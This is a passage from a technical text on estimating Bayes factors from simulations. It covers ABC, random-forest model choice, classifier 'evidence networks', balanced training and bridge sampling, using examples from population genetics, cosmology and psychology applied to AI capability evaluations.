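In the second, harder experiment, the third population had appeared only five generations ago, either as a mixture of the other two or as a branch of the first, and there were up to six unknown quantities. With 24 statistics, ABC and importance sampling reached opposite conclusions for 26% of the data sets, and the correlation between their probabilities was 0.643. Importance sampling is also an approximation, but its estimates barely changed when Robert and colleagues repeated it ten times on five of the data sets.

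The 26% measures how often the two methods disagree, not how often ABC is wrong. When they disagree about which of two histories is true, one of them is right, and with so little data it may be ABC. To measure ABC's actual errors, Robert and colleagues used their software to apply it to simulated data whose history was known. ABC chose wrongly 20% of the time in the first experiment, and 14.5% or 12.5% of the time in the second, depending on which history was true. It was therefore wrong less often in the second experiment, even though its probabilities there were further from those based on the likelihood.

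Robert and colleagues also simulated 100 larger data sets, with 50 markers and 100 individuals per population. The importance sampling took more than 12 days on a cluster of 376 processors. Both methods gave the true history a probability close to 1, and ABC chose it for all or nearly all of the data sets. This is reassuring about ABC's choices, but every data set came from the mixture history, so a bias towards that history would not have shown up. The test is also a poor check on the strength of evidence, because probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 are both close to 1 but, with even prior odds, correspond to Bayes factors of 99 and 9,999.

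With real data, there is usually no likelihood to settle such differences. *ABC inference of multi-population divergence with admixture from unphased population genomic data* (2014) compared seven possible histories of the gall wasp *Biorhiza pallida*. Counting the kept simulations gave substantially different probabilities from fitting a regression to them. The researchers preferred the counts, partly because the counts were consistent across tolerances. But an ABC estimate can also stabilize at the wrong value, as the time-series example in the previous section showed.

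### Choosing with one forest and estimating the error with another

Stoehr, Pudlo and Cucala (2014), in *Adaptive ABC model choice and geometric summary statistics*, proposed treating the comparison of hypotheses as a classification problem. The analyst first asks which hypothesis fits best, and then how likely that choice is to be wrong for data like those observed. They estimated the second quantity by averaging the errors on nearby simulated cases, which works only with a handful of summaries. Pudlo, Marin and colleagues (2015), in *Reliable ABC model choice via random forests*, replaced both steps with random forests, which can handle more than a hundred:

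1. Simulate many data sets under each hypothesis. Record the summary statistics of each one and the hypothesis that produced it.
2. Train a forest of several hundred decision trees to predict the hypothesis. A decision tree asks a series of questions such as "is this statistic below 0.3?" Each tree learns from a random sample of the simulations and considers a random subset of the statistics at each question.
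3. Give the observed summaries to every tree and choose the hypothesis with the most votes.
4. Return to the simulations. Predict the hypothesis for each one, using only the trees that did not learn from it, and record whether the prediction was wrong.
5. Train a second forest to predict these errors from the summary statistics, and apply it to the observed summaries.

Write *ĥ*(*s*) for the hypothesis that the first forest chooses when the summaries are *s*. Step 4 gives the prior error rate, *τ*, which is the average over all simulated cases. Step 5 estimates *τ*(*s*), the error rate among cases with the observed summaries:

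$$\tau=P(\hat h(S)\neq H),\qquad \tau(s)=P(\hat h(S)\neq H\mid S=s)$$

The probability of the chosen hypothesis, given the summaries, is 1 − *τ*(*s*). With two hypotheses and even prior odds, the Bayes factor in favour of the chosen one is therefore (1 − *τ*(*s*))/*τ*(*s*).

### Votes are not probabilities

The share of trees that vote for a hypothesis can't replace the second forest's estimate of its probability, because that share depends on how the analyst grew the trees. Suppose that 60% of the simulations resembling the observed result come from H1, so that its probability is 60%. Each tree sorts the simulations into small groups and votes for the most common hypothesis in the group that matches the observed result. If each group contains a single simulation, about 60% of the trees will vote for H1. If each contains 100, about 97% will, because a random sample of 100 nearly always has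 a majority from H1.

Pudlo and colleagues found a large gap between the share of votes and the estimated probability in a simulated example with three possible histories. For one difficult data set, 261 of 500 trees (52%) voted for the winning history, but the second forest gave it a probability of 0.756. Marin and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared two histories of human populations. Of 500 trees, 473 voted for the winner, which would mean a Bayes factor of about 18 if the votes were probabilities. The second forest put the probability above 0.999, which means a Bayes factor of more than 999.

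Nobody could calculate the exact probabilities in either case, so the second forest's figures are estimates too. Pudlo and colleagues checked the method on the two time-series models from the previous section, where the exact probabilities can be calculated. The second forest tended to underestimate the probability of the chosen model when the true value was high. Its estimates also did not reveal when the first forest had chosen a different model from the exact calculation. Both forests use only the summaries, so the second cannot account for evidence that the summaries left out.

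Shaker and Hüllermeier, in *Random forest calibration*, mention a common claim that random forests are well calibrated compared with other machine-learning methods. An evaluator would still need to test the particular forest before reporting its output as a Bayes factor.

### Error rates and computing costs

The task in the simulated example was to determine whether a third population came from the first, the second, or a mixture of both. The data were 1,000 single-letter DNA differences in 25 individuals from each population. For the human example, Pudlo and colleagues used 50,000 such differences in 120 people: Yoruba from Nigeria, Han Chinese, British people, and Americans of African ancestry. They compared six histories, which differed in whether people left Africa once or twice and in whether the American group had recent European ancestors, East Asian ones, or neither.

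The table gives the prior error rates with 50,000 simulations. Discriminant axes are weighted sums of the summary statistics, chosen to separate the hypotheses as far as possible.

| Method | Simulated example, three histories | Human populations, six histories |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ABC on all summaries | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Standard ABC on discriminant axes only | 22.6% | 5.7% |
| Random forest on summaries and axes | 18.1% | 4.2% |

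The forest had the lowest error rate in both examples. But for the human data, most of the improvement came from the discriminant axes, which reduced the error from 17.8% to 5.7% without a forest. The forest selected a scenario with a single departure from Africa and recent European ancestry in the American group, with an estimated probability of 0.998. Pudlo and colleagues did not find this result surprising, given earlier research.

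Simulating 10,000 human data sets took seven hours on a computer with 32 processors. With those simulations, the forest had an error rate of 5.0%, lower than standard ABC achieved with 50,000. Standard analyses usually use at least 100,000 simulations per history, which would have taken 17 days. The forest therefore saves time compared with customary practice, but standard ABC on the discriminant axes also had an error rate of only 6.3% with 10,000 simulations.

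Pudlo and colleagues recommend 5,000 to 10,000 simulations per hypothesis. They also recommend checking that the error rate hardly changes when the analyst leaves some simulations out. In the human example, the error rate was 4.22% with 40,000 simulations and 4.18% with 50,000. *Tracing the Holocene hybrid origin of cultivated walnut in southwestern China* (2026) used fewer simulations than recommended, about 2,000 for each of the five histories it compared.

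Useless summaries also reduce a forest's accuracy much less than they reduce that of standard ABC. In the earlier example with three distributions, Marin and colleagues found that the four columns of random noise that made standard ABC much less accurate raised the forest's error rate only from 27.6% to 28.8%. An evaluator could therefore give a forest the score on every task family, the number of commands and the time spent, without knowing in advance which matter. However, 100 columns of noise raised the forest's error rate to 39%.

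### From the average error to the result in hand

An evaluator can measure a method's average error rate without computing a likelihood, by simulating evaluations under H1 and H0, applying the method to each, and counting the wrong choices. But the error rate for the evaluator's actual result can differ greatly from this average.

In the first section's example, a model gets two attempts at one task. Suppose the evaluator chooses H1 after two successes and H0 after two failures, and tosses a coin to choose after one of each. With even prior odds, this choice is wrong 25% of the time overall, but 12.7% of the time when both attempts have the same result and 50% when they differ. An evaluator who converted the overall rate into odds would always report 3 to 1 for the chosen hypothesis. The correct Bayes factor is 6.88 in its favour when the results match and 1 when they differ. The figure of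 3 to 1 is right only for a reader who learns which hypothesis the evaluator chose and nothing else.

Pudlo and colleagues met the same problem with real data on the harlequin ladybird, an Asian species that people had repeatedly released in North America to control aphids. They compared ten possible sources for its first recorded outbreak in the east of the continent. The first forest chose the wrong source in 34% of simulated cases, but for the real data the second forest estimated a 54% chance that the chosen source was wrong, which gives that source a probability of 0.46. An earlier ABC analysis had picked the same source with a probability of about 0.6.

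The average error also depends on which cases the evaluator simulates. Very weak and very strong AI models are easy to classify, so including many of them lowers the average even if the method cannot separate models near the threshold.

Choosing a hypothesis is easier than measuring the evidence for it, because with even prior odds the choice depends only on whether the Bayes factor is above or below 1. Stoehr and colleagues warn that tuning ABC to make the fewest wrong choices does not make its probabilities reliable. In the simulated example with three populations, standard ABC with 10,000 simulations chose most accurately when it kept only the nine closest to the data. Nine simulations can give a reasonable majority, but they only produce probabilities in steps of one ninth. With two hypotheses, a split of eight to one would give a Bayes factor of 8, and the next possible value would be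 infinity.

The second forest has a milder version of this problem. If the true chance of error is 1 in 10,000, even a thousand similar simulations will usually contain no errors, so the forest cannot distinguish a Bayes factor of 10,000 from one of a million.

*Fitness landscapes of human microsatellites* (2024) describes avoiding the calculation of Bayes factors as an advantage of random forests. This makes sense for a biologist who mainly wants to know which history is most plausible, but it is less helpful for deciding about safeguards. The developer in the earlier example needed a Bayes factor below 0.09 to justify leaving safeguards off. A method could correctly choose H0 whether the factor was 0.5 or 0.05, but only 0.05 would meet that threshold.

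Evaluators could run the same kind of check as Robert and colleagues by simulating a version of their evaluation small enough to have a usable likelihood, such as a few task families with a beta-binomial model, and comparing the estimated Bayes factors with the exact ones. Good agreement might not carry over to the full evaluation. With the same 24 statistics, ABC and the likelihood almost always favored the same history when there was one unknown quantity, but they favored different histories for 26% of the data sets in the more complicated experiment.

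## A neural network trained to report the Bayes factor

A classifier trained on equal numbers of evaluations simulated under H1 and H0 can give the Bayes factor as well as pick a hypothesis. If its output is an accurate probability, the corresponding odds are the Bayes factor. A random forest's votes are not accurate probabilities, so Pudlo and colleagues needed a second forest. A neural network can produce accurate probabilities directly, because its training penalises wrong probabilities as well as wrong choices.

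### From labelled simulations to odds

The evaluator simulates equal numbers of evaluations under H1 and H0 and labels each with its hypothesis. The network takes a result *x* and returns a number *f*(*x*) between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to reduce its average loss, which is a penalty for each poor output. The usual penalty is cross-entropy: −log *f*(*x*) for a result from H1, and −log(1 − *f*(*x*)) for a result from H0. Over very many simulations, the average loss is

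$$L[f]=\frac12\int\Big[-p(x\mid H_1)\log f(x)-p(x\mid H_0)\log\big(1-f(x)\big)\Big]dx$$

A flexible enough network can change its output for one result without changing its output for any other. We can therefore minimise the expression in brackets separately at each *x*. Setting its derivative with respect to *f*(*x*) to zero gives

$$-\frac{p(x\mid H_1)}{f(x)}+\frac{p(x\mid H_0)}{1-f(x)}=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad f^*(x)=\frac{p(x\mid H_1)}{p(x\mid H_1)+p(x\mid H_0)}$$

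The best output, *f*\*(*x*), is the posterior probability of H1 when the prior odds are even. Its odds, *f*\*/(1 − *f*\*), are the Bayes factor. In the example with two attempts at one task, the best output after two successes is 0.585 / (0.585 + 0.085) = 0.873, so the Bayes factor is 6.88.

The derivation does not involve the unknown quantities *θ* because the sampling averages over them. For each training example, the simulator draws *θ* from the prior, uses it to produce a result, and then discards it, so each result appears in the training set in proportion to its marginal likelihood. The prior still shapes the training set, so an evaluator who wants a different prior has to simulate again or reweight the existing simulations.

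Many scientists use similar classifiers to estimate *θ* instead. They give the network both *θ* and *x*, and train it to tell matched pairs from shuffled ones. *Simulation-based tension quantification of the cosmic dipole* (2026) explains that the training pairs alone determine which ratio the network learns, and that labelling the data by hypothesis makes this ratio the Bayes factor.

The evaluator can easily correct for unequal numbers of training simulations. With *n*<sub>1</sub> simulations from H1 and *n*<sub>0</sub> from H0, the network's odds approach *B* × *n*<sub>1</sub>/*n*<sub>0</sub>, so dividing them by *n*<sub>1</sub>/*n*<sub>0</sub> recovers *B*. If three times as many simulations came from H1 as from H0, the odds after two successes would be 20.6, and dividing by 3 would give 6.88.

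### Choosing the loss

Cross-entropy is awkward for strong evidence. A Bayes factor of one million corresponds to an output of 0.999999 and a factor of ten million to 0.9999999, so a tiny error in the output causes a large error in the factor. A program that stores the output as a 32-bit floating-point number will round it to exactly 1 once the factor passes about 34 million.

Jeffrey and Wandelt (2023), in *Evidence Networks*, compare losses that avoid this by making the network output the logarithm of the Bayes factor, or a simple function of it. The exponential loss is *e*<sup>−*f*/2</sup> for a result from H1 and *e*<sup>*f*/2</sup> for one from H0. Minimising it at each *x*, as before, gives

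$$-\tfrac12\,p(x\mid H_1)\,e^{-f/2}+\tfrac12\,p(x\mid H_0)\,e^{f/2}=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad f^*(x)=\log B(x)$$

The exponential loss penalises extreme mistakes much more heavily than cross-entropy does. If the network reports a Bayes factor of 10,000 in favour of H1 for a result that came from H0, the cross-entropy penalty is 9.2 and the exponential penalty is 100.

Jeffrey and Wandelt recommend a variant, the l-POP-exponential loss, whose name is short for "leaky parity-odd power". It replaces *f* in the exponential loss with

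$$J(f)=f+f\,|f|$$

so the best output satisfies *J*(*f*\*) = log *B*. To report a log factor of 20, which is a Bayes factor of about 485 million, the network only has to output 4.

| Loss | Penalty for a result from H1 | Penalty for a result from H0 | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log *f* | −log(1 − *f*) | Probability of H1 |
| Exponential | *e*<sup>−*f*/2</sup> | *e*<sup>*f*/2</sup> | log *B* |
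| l-POP-exponential | *e*<sup>−*J*(*f*)/2</sup> | *e*<sup>*J*(*f*)/2</sup> | The *f* for which *J*(*f*) = log *B* |

Other tests rank the losses differently. *Learning Likelihood Ratios with Neural Network Classifiers* (Rizvi, Pettee and Nachman, 2023) tested a "square-root" loss that is identical to the exponential loss when the network outputs the logarithm of the ratio. For two heavily overlapping bell curves, switching to the logarithm cut this loss's average error from 0.037 to 0.0075, slightly below cross-entropy's 0.0081. But in five two-dimensional tests it had the largest errors of the four losses compared, though in two of those tests the differences were within the noise. The rankings may differ from Jeffrey and Wandelt's because they wanted accuracy across many orders of magnitude, whereas the true ratios for the bell curves lay mostly between 0.5 and 2. An evaluator should therefore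 compare losses on a simplified version of the evaluation for which the exact Bayes factor is known.

### A time series with a known answer

Jeffrey and Wandelt tested their method on simulated time series of 100 values each. Each series was a sum of waves with random weights, plus noise that grew along the series. One model also included a linear trend of unknown slope, for a total of 100 unknown quantities, and the other had no trend. Every random quantity followed a normal distribution, so they could calculate the exact Bayes factor for each series and compare it with the network's estimate.

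They trained four networks on a million simulated series, using the l-POP-exponential loss, and averaged the outputs. The typical error in the log Bayes factor was about 0.02, so a true factor of 1,000 would usually be estimated at between about 980 and 1,020. The estimates stayed accurate across many orders of magnitude. Averaging helped considerably because networks that start from different random weights make partly different errors.

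With a single network, estimates based on the cross-entropy loss drifted away from the exact values once the Bayes factor was moderately high. The exponential loss reduced the drift, and with the l-POP-exponential loss it was no longer apparent.

Jeffrey and Wandelt also ran nested sampling, a standard algorithm that calculates a marginal likelihood by exploring possible values of *θ*. They gave it the exact likelihood, which the networks did not have. The networks' estimates were still consistently more accurate, even though training used only about one simulation for every 100 likelihood calculations in nested sampling. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged nested sampling, because they stopped it after 100 million calculations.

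Another alternative is density estimation, in which one network learns the probability of the data under H1, another learns it under H0, and the analyst divides one by the other. Jeffrey and Wandelt had to shorten the series to 20 values, with 20 unknown quantities, to make this manageable, and the density estimators' error was still more than ten times the classifier's. A classifier only has to learn where the two distributions differ, while density estimators have to learn the whole shape of each, and the errors in the two estimates combine in the ratio. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) adds that classifiers can use more flexible, and usually more efficient, network designs than typical density estimators.

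These results show that a network can recover exact Bayes factors from simulations alone, even with 100 unknown quantities. However, the simulated signals were smooth with normally distributed noise, and generating a million of them takes little compute. An agent's record of successes, dead ends and retries is more irregular, so the error may not stay as low as 0.02.

### Checking the network without the answer

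An evaluator who needs a network usually has no exact Bayes factors to compare it with. Jeffrey and Wandelt propose a blind coverage test, which needs only fresh simulations with known labels:

1. Run the trained network on simulations that it did not learn from.
2. Convert each reported Bayes factor into a probability of H1, assuming even prior odds.
3. Group the simulations by that probability, for example 0.78 to 0.82.
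4. Compare the share of each group that really came from H1 with the reported probability.

If the network reports a factor of 4 for 1,000 simulated evaluations, 800 of them should have come from H1, give or take a binomial standard deviation of 13. The test checks whether the reported factors are calibrated on simulated data, to within sampling error.

Large factors are difficult to check this way. Of 10,000 simulations with a reported factor of 1,000, only about 10 should come from H0, give or take 3. A count of 10 would also be unsurprising if the true factor were 750 or 1,500. If strong results are rare, producing 10,000 such simulations may take a very large number of runs.

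A network can also pass the test without using most of the evidence. In the two-attempt example, a network would still pass if its only input were whether the model succeeded at least once.

Jeffrey and Wandelt applied the whole procedure to the Dark Energy Survey, a telescope project in Chile that measures how matter bends the light of distant galaxies. The bending makes neighbouring galaxies appear slightly aligned, but galaxies may also line up on their own, which would distort the measurements. One hypothesis included this intrinsic alignment and the other did not. They simulated 20,000 data sets under each hypothesis and trained 13 networks, which passed the coverage test. For the real data, the networks gave

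$$\log_{10}B=-0.8\pm0.3$$

The result favours no intrinsic alignment by about 6 to 1, with a range of about 3 to 1 up to 13 to 1 within one standard error. In the same units, this uncertainty is more than thirty times the error of 0.02 in the time-series test. It also reflects only the disagreement among the 13 networks, so it would not include a mistake they all shared. Jeffrey and Wandelt present the result as a demonstration, partly because they simplified the sources of measurement error.

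The application also shows that the method needs some tuning. The recommended form of the l-POP-exponential loss made some networks overfit, or learn accidental features of their training data, so Jeffrey and Wandelt switched to a milder form.

### Overconfidence and balance

With too few simulations, a network can report stronger evidence than the data contain. Suppose an unusual pattern of results appears three times in the training set, each time under H1. A network that fits the training data closely will report overwhelming evidence for H1 from that pattern, even if the pattern is only twice as common under H1 as under H0.

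*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) tested whether methods that estimate *θ* are overconfident, using seven test problems from physics, epidemiology and other fields. It checked, for instance, whether regions that should contain the true value 95% of the time did so at least that often. Every method tested, including classifiers and versions of ABC, could produce regions that were too small. Averaging several networks reduced the problem. Classifiers that report Bayes factors learn in the same way and could fail for the same reason, though these tests did not measure Bayes factors between hypotheses.

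Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation*, propose a remedy that works for any classifier with two classes. They call a classifier balanced if its average output on data from H1 and its average output on data from H0 add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{H_1}[\hat f(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{H_0}[\hat f(x)]=1$$

Here *f̂* is the trained network's output and *f*\* is the exact probability of H1. The exact probability is always balanced, so enforcing balance does not rule it out. In the two-attempt example, its average is 0.687 under H1 and 0.313 under H0.

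Delaunoy and colleagues prove that every balanced classifier satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{H_1}\!\left[\frac{f^*(x)}{\hat f(x)}\right]\ge1,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{H_0}\!\left[\frac{1-f^*(x)}{1-\hat f(x)}\right]\ge1$$

On data from H1, the ratio of the exact probability of H1 to the reported one averages at least 1. The same holds for H0 on data from H0. Delaunoy and colleagues conclude that a balanced classifier tends to be less confident than the exact calculation, but they stress that this holds only on average and that they cannot guarantee it for any single report.

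The guarantee is weak, as the two-attempt example shows. Suppose a network reports 99 to 1 for H1 after two successes, 99 to 1 for H0 after two failures, and even odds otherwise. The network is perfectly balanced because its exaggerations in the two directions cancel, but the correct odds for H1 after two successes are only 6.88 to 1. A blind coverage test would expose the error, since only 87% of the results reported at 99 to 1 for H1 would come from H1. An evaluator who uses balancing therefore still needs the coverage test.

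Balancing adds a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant times the squared difference between the sum of the two averages and 1. Delaunoy and colleagues set the constant to 100 and compared balanced and ordinary networks on several scientific problems, using between 1,024 and 131,072 training simulations. The ordinary networks were often overconfident, especially with few simulations. The balanced networks were cautious on average for every problem and every number of simulations.

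When simulations were scarce, the balanced networks gave less precise estimates than the ordinary ones, but the gap closed as the number of simulations grew. In one test with 1,024 simulations, raising the constant to about 1,000 or more pushed the network towards outputting 0.5 for everything, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of 1. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) offers another option for slow simulators. It uses Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible settings of a network's weights, and these reduced overconfidence without a balancing penalty.

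Delaunoy and colleagues prefer caution because wrongly excluding a true value does more damage than failing to exclude a false one. For dangerous capabilities, which error is safer depends on the decision rule. If safeguards stay on until the evidence for H0 is strong, a Bayes factor too close to 1 only keeps them on for longer. If a developer adds safeguards only after strong evidence for H1, the same error could leave a dangerous model without safeguards.

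### Bayes factor networks in 2026

Astronomers have continued to test these networks in harder settings. Leeney, Gessey-Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Neural Bayes Ratio Estimation for Experimental Design Optimisation*, trained one for REACH, a radio experiment that looks for a faint signal from hydrogen in the early universe. Emission from our galaxy is 10,000 to 100,000 times brighter than the signal. They generated new simulations throughout training, so the network never received the same data twice and could not memorise them.

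They compared the network with nested sampling on 1,600 simulated data sets. The two methods' estimates broadly agreed, but above a log Bayes factor of about 10 (a Bayes factor of about 22,000), the network's estimates levelled off below those of nested sampling. This happened even though the exponential loss sets no ceiling on the network's output. For most decisions about safeguards, the difference between a Bayes factor of 22,000 and one of a million would not matter.

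A more important difference is that nested sampling gave some data sets without a signal a Bayes factor above 1, while the network consistently gave such data sets factors below 1. Leeney and colleagues suggest that the network may be more robust against false alarms. But no method can choose more accurately, on average, than exact Bayes factors calculated from the same data, so either nested sampling made errors or the network had extra information. They mention that training went ten times faster when they gave the network some of the simulator's hidden quantities as inputs. If the network in the comparison had those inputs, its task was easier than nested sampling's. An evaluator has to avoid such inputs, because nobody can supply them for a real AI model.

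Popovic, Grayling and colleagues (2026), in *A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations*, used a classifier to compare seven explanations of why certain exploding stars differ in brightness. They simulated 100,000 data sets under each explanation. They rescaled the classifier's output by a constant, called the temperature, to correct its overall confidence. They ran each comparison five times and took the median.

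As a check, Popovic and colleagues simulated data from each of six of the explanations and compared the explanation that generated the data with their standard one. The classifier's Bayes factors favoured the true explanation every time, but they ranged only from about 1.8 to 21. Without the exact Bayes factors, nobody can tell whether the data contained little evidence or the classifier missed some of it. On the real data, they concluded that neither the Bayes factors nor a conventional measure of fit was enough on its own to compare the explanations.

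### Reading an evaluation log

For AI evaluations, a network's main advantage over standard ABC is that it can use task-by-task results without needing simulations that closely match them. In the earlier comparison of a single success rate (A) with a separate rate for each task family (B), ABC could not match the full set of scores (5, 5, 0, 0), because A almost never produces it.

A network can use other results to estimate the Bayes factor for a rare one. For scores that add up to 10, the exact log Bayes factor for B is 8.0 minus a contribution from each family: 0 for a score of 0 or 5, 1.6 for a score of 1 or 4, and 2.3 for a score of 2 or 3. A network can learn about these contributions from common results such as (4, 3, 2, 1) and combine them for a rare result. Its accuracy depends on the network's design and training, and the estimate is least reliable for results unlike any in the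 training set.

An evaluation log could supply much more than scores, such as the order of the steps, the number of retries and the computing budget left at each stage. Jeffrey and Wandelt note that the method works with any network design, including designs for sequences. But the simulator has to produce all of the network's inputs. If it generates only successes and failures, the network cannot use the commands an agent typed. Simulating commands as well would give the network more information, but it would also add features that might differ from those of real models.

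The network must also take results that share an unknown quantity as one input. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) shows that adding up separate log Bayes factors for such results overstates the evidence. Ten attempts by one AI model all depend on that model's unknown ability, so the network should receive all ten together.

Some evaluations compare more than two hypotheses, such as that the model is capable, that it is incapable, and that it is incapable but saw leaked solutions. The evaluator could train a network for each pair. Mishra-Sharma warns that the networks' estimates can be inconsistent, favouring the first hypothesis over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. The paper fits one consistent set of values to all the pairwise estimates, and a poor fit is a sign that the estimates are inconsistent.

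A network cannot recover information that the evaluators did not record. If they recorded only the total score, the network can at best report the Bayes factor for that total.

More observations can help even when improving the network cannot. In one of Mishra-Sharma's tests, the task was to use simulated images of galaxies to infer how dark matter is distributed. With four images, 96% of the initial probability went to a model with no small clumps of dark matter, although the simulated galaxies contained many. When the test was repeated once with twenty images, that share fell to 4%.

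Evaluators can estimate in advance how much evidence extra records would add. They can simulate the evaluation with and without those records, train a network on each version, and compare the average log Bayes factors. In the four-family example, the exact averages when B is true are 2.3 bits with all four scores and 0.6 bits with only the total.

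## Experiments with many people: nested data and tests of the estimates

Data from psychology experiments have the same layout as an evaluation log, since each person completes many trials, just as an AI model makes many attempts at each task. Trials by one person resemble each other, as prompts from the same family do, so psychologists compare hypotheses using two-level models. They have estimated the Bayes factors with both trained networks and a conventional algorithm, and developed ways to test the estimates.

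### Trials within people

A two-level model first draws the group-level quantities *η*, such as the average memory of people in general and how much it varies. It then draws each person's own quantities *θ<sub>m</sub>* from the distribution that *η* describes, and each of that person's trials *x<sub>mn</sub>* from a distribution that depends on *θ<sub>m</sub>*. The marginal likelihood averages over everything except the data:

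$$p(x\mid H)=\int p(\eta\mid H)\prod_{m}\left[\int p(\theta_m\mid\eta,H)\prod_{n}p(x_{mn}\mid\theta_m,H)\,d\theta_m\right]d\eta$$

The beta-binomial model of AI scores has this form, with tasks in place of people, and its integral in brackets has an exact formula, which most psychological models lack. A model with four unknown quantities per person has 160 for 40 people, plus the group-level ones. Drawing values from the prior and averaging the likelihood does not work well, because almost every draw fits the data badly and the average depends on the few that fit.

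The usual solution is bridge sampling. Let *θ* now stand for all the unknown quantities together, and let *q*(*θ*) be the likelihood times the prior. The analyst draws many values from the posterior distribution and many from a simpler distribution *g* that resembles it, and then calculates

$$p(x\mid H)=\frac{\text{average of } h(\theta)\,q(\theta) \text{ over draws from } g}{\text{average of } h(\theta)\,g(\theta) \text{ over draws from the posterior}}$$

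The posterior density is *q*(*θ*)/*p*(*x* | H), so with unlimited draws the two averages differ only by the factor *p*(*x* | H). The function *h* gives most weight to values of *θ* that are plausible under both distributions, and these values form the "bridge" between them.

Bridge sampling needs a likelihood that a computer can evaluate, and about ten times as many posterior draws as ordinary estimation. It also has no strong guarantee of accuracy. A Bayes factor cannot be negative, but in one of the 500 simulated experiments in *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues, 2021), bridge sampling gave a negative value because the algorithm had not converged.

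### A network that ignores order

Elsemüller, Schnuerch and colleagues (2023), in *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, trained a classifier on simulated two-level data. In its simplest form, their network condenses each person's trials into a summary *s<sub>m</sub>*, and then condenses the summaries into one list of numbers, *z*:

$$s_m=a\Big(\sum_n b(x_{mn})\Big),\qquad z=c\Big(\sum_m d(s_m)\Big)$$

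Here *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are small networks trained together, and a classifier converts *z* into a probability for each hypothesis. Because the order of terms doesn't affect a sum, shuffling the people or the trials within one person leaves the output unchanged, but moving a trial from one person to another can change it. With task families in place of people, such a network would give the scores (5, 5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0, 5) the same Bayes factor but could give (3, 2, 3, 2) a different one.

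This design suits independent attempts at a task. Ignoring the order of the tasks is safe only if the hypotheses treat all tasks alike. If H1 predicts success specifically on the hardest tasks, the evaluator has to record the task's identity or difficulty with each attempt. The order of the steps within an attempt also matters. For such data, Elsemüller and colleagues suggest replacing the lowest level of the network with one designed for sequences.

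They compared the network with bridge sampling on two problems with usable likelihoods. The first was to decide whether a group average was exactly zero or some unknown number, using 50 groups of 50 normally distributed observations. The second was to distinguish two theories of recognition memory, using data from 25 simulated people who each judged 50 items as old or new. Accuracy is the share of 100 simulated data sets for which a method gave the higher probability to the model that produced the data.

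| | Bridge sampling | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, group averages | 86% | 84% |
| Time, group averages | 152 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Accuracy, memory theories | 95% | 95% |
| Time, memory theories | more than 6 hours | 55 minutes |

The two-point difference in accuracy is well within sampling error. Training takes up almost all of the network's time, so the network is slower than bridge sampling when there are only a few data sets to analyse.

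The network was also well calibrated on average. Elsemüller and colleagues ran a coverage test on 5,000 new data sets and sorted the reported probabilities into 15 bins. The average gap between reported probabilities and actual frequencies, called the expected calibration error, was 0.014 for the group averages and 0.009 for the memory theories.

On individual data sets, the largest disagreements with bridge sampling were modest. In one data set, the network's estimated probability was 0.79 and bridge sampling's was 0.67, which correspond to Bayes factors of 3.8 and 2.0. But above a Bayes factor of about 13,000, the network's estimates levelled off while those of bridge sampling kept rising. Elsemüller and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which barely falls when a network's estimate moves from 0.9999 to 0.99999. Using more precise arithmetic made no difference.

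They also trained a single network to handle data sets with 1 to 100 groups and 1 to 100 observations per group. It was well calibrated for most of these sizes, but less so with five or fewer observations per group. AI evaluators often have only a few attempts per task, so they would do better to train a network for the number of tasks and attempts they have.

### Four models of a decision

Elsemüller and colleagues then applied the method to a comparison that bridge sampling could not handle. Their data came from 40 people who had each made 900 quick choices, such as judging colours or deciding whether a string of letters was a word. In a diffusion model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of the two answers. A Lévy flight model allows occasional large jumps in the evidence, which makes the likelihood intractable. Each model had a basic version and a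 full version that also let quantities such as the rate of accumulation vary from trial to trial.

To save computing time, they first trained the network on 10,000 simulated experiments per model with 100 trials per person, then on 2,000 per model with all 900 trials. The whole process took 55 minutes.

| Model | Posterior probability | Bayes factor for the full diffusion model against it |
|---|---|---|
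| Basic diffusion | 0.00008 | 10,400 |
| Basic Lévy flight | 0.01 | 78 |
| Full diffusion | 0.78 | – |
| Full Lévy flight | 0.21 | 3.7 |

The evidence for variation between trials is much stronger than the evidence against jumps. An earlier analysis that scored each person separately and then combined the scores leaned towards the full Lévy flight model instead. The factor of 3.7 also depends on a constant that sets the size of the noise. Elsemüller and colleagues had to fix its value, used a different one in an earlier version of the paper, and warn that the results are highly sensitive to it. A simulator of AI evaluations would contain many such constants, and an evaluator could vary each one to see whether the Bayes factor changes.

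### Checking that the average equals the prior

Nobody knows the exact Bayes factors for most two-level models, so Schad and colleagues test an estimation method on simulated data. They call the procedure simulation-based calibration:

1. Choose H1 or H0 at random, according to their prior probabilities.
2. Draw the unknown quantities from that hypothesis's prior and simulate a data set.
3. Estimate the Bayes factor for the simulated data with the method under test.
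4. Convert it into a posterior probability of H1, using the same prior probabilities as in the first step.
5. Repeat many times and compare the average posterior probability with the prior probability.

With exact Bayes factors, the two must agree in the long run:

$$\int P(H_1\mid x)\,p(x)\,dx=\int P(H_1)\,p(x\mid H_1)\,dx=P(H_1)$$

Schad and colleagues applied this to bridge sampling, using a simulated experiment on response times with 15 people, two conditions and two trials per person in each condition. The two hypotheses, that the condition affected the average response time and that it did not, each had a prior probability of 50%. Over 500 simulations, the average posterior probability of an effect was 49.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.5% to 54.3%. This is consistent with accurate estimates but does not rule out a bias of three or four percentage points.

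They then changed the fitted models to assume that the condition affected everyone equally, although in the simulations it affected some people more than others. The average rose to 58.6%, because the models treated differences between people as an overall effect. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake when testing whether a new tool improves a model's performance. If the tool helps on some tasks and hurts on others, a method that assumes an equal effect on every task will tend to overstate the evidence for an overall improvement.

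### Errors that the average hides

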